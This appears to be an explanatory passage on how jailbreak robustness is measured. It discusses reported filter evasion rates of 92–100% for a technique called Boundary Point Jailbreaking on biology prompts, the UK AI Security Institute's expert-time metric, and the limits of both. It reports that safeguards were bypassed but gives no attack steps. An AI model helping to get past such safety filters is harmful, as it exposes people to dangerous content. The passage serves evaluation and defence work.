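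In 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported an evasion rate. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology prompts and counted how often Anthropic's filter let the exchange through. Boundary Point Jailbreaking evaded the filter 92% to 100% of the time on the three Claude models that use it. With only 25 prompts, the 95% interval around 92% runs from 75% to 98%. The evasion rate estimates how often the filter fails to block an exchange. It differs from an ASR because a filter should also let refusals through, so a separate check would have to show how often the model then gives a harmful answer.

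The UK AI Security Institute reports how much effort a jailbreak takes instead of a percentage. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute's staff, gives the two times as about ten minutes for the first model and more than seven hours for the second.

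If a team eventually breaks every model it tests, its success rate is always 100%, but the time its experts need still varies and can show progress. Expert time also reflects the effort an attack takes more directly than the number of calls to the target model does.

Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric". In the example, the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes don't include the work of inventing that attack. Once the team has a method for the second model, breaking that model again could also take minutes. The comparison also uses only one time per model. If such times varied as randomly as the wait for a rare event, the times for two equally robust models would differ by a factor of 40 or more about 5% of the time.

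The time also depends heavily on the kind of harm. On one model, the team needed about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. Davies attributes the difference to companies targeting a few dangerous subjects, and adds that a model can look very robust in its developer's report while users quickly get it to produce other harmful material. An average over a broad list such as HarmBench could also hide this difference, because weak protection in most subjects would obscure strong protection in one.
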